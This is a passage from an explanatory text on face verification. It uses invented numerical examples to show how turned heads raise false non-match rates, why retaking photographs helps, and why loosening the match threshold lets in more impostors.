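In an invented example, 10% of genuine attempts show strongly turned heads. The verifier rejects half of these and 1% of the others, so 5.9% of genuine attempts fail. If the gate rejects every turned picture and everyone affected retakes it facing the camera, the failure rate falls to 1%. If nobody can retake the picture, the 10% rejected by the gate also go unverified, and the failure rate rises to 10.9%. The FNMR among accepted pictures is 1% in both cases.

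Retaking photographs works at a border gate or on a phone, but not with surveillance footage. In a remote exam, the software could skip a picture of a turned head and take another a few seconds later instead of flagging the candidate. The software would have to limit the number of skips, or an impostor could avoid every check by looking away. After several skips, it could ask the candidate to face the camera.

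Retaking the image with the person facing the camera removes every effect of the turn at once. This is useful to an operator because it works whichever effect caused the problem, but for the same reason a successful retake is little help in identifying the cause of the original failure.

### Why loosening the threshold is a poor substitute

The owner of a system sets its threshold, as Grother notes in a talk on how verifiers work, so loosening it is the easiest change and requires no new network, camera or photograph. This reduces false non-matches on turned faces, but it applies to every comparison, so the system also becomes more likely to accept impostors, including those who look straight into the camera.

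In the earlier invented example, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.72 cut the FNMR for profiles from 84% to 42%. Now suppose that the distances between frontal impostors and the reference image follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, and that 0.1% of them lie below 0.60. Their mean is then about 0.85, and 5.6% of them lie below 0.72:

| Threshold | FNMR, profile | FNMR, frontal | FMR, frontal |
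|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 84% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.72 | 42% | 0.01% | 5.6% |

If one genuine probe in 20 is a profile and the rest are frontal, the overall false non-match rate (FNMR) falls from 4.8% to 2.1%, but the verifier then accepts one frontal impostor in 18 instead of one in 1,000.

Loosening the threshold only for turned probes would leave frontal comparisons unaffected, but it would require a reliable estimate of the angle, and impostors could choose the pose that gave them the best chance. The operator can instead reduce the FNMR without accepting more impostors by using a better network or retaking the photograph.
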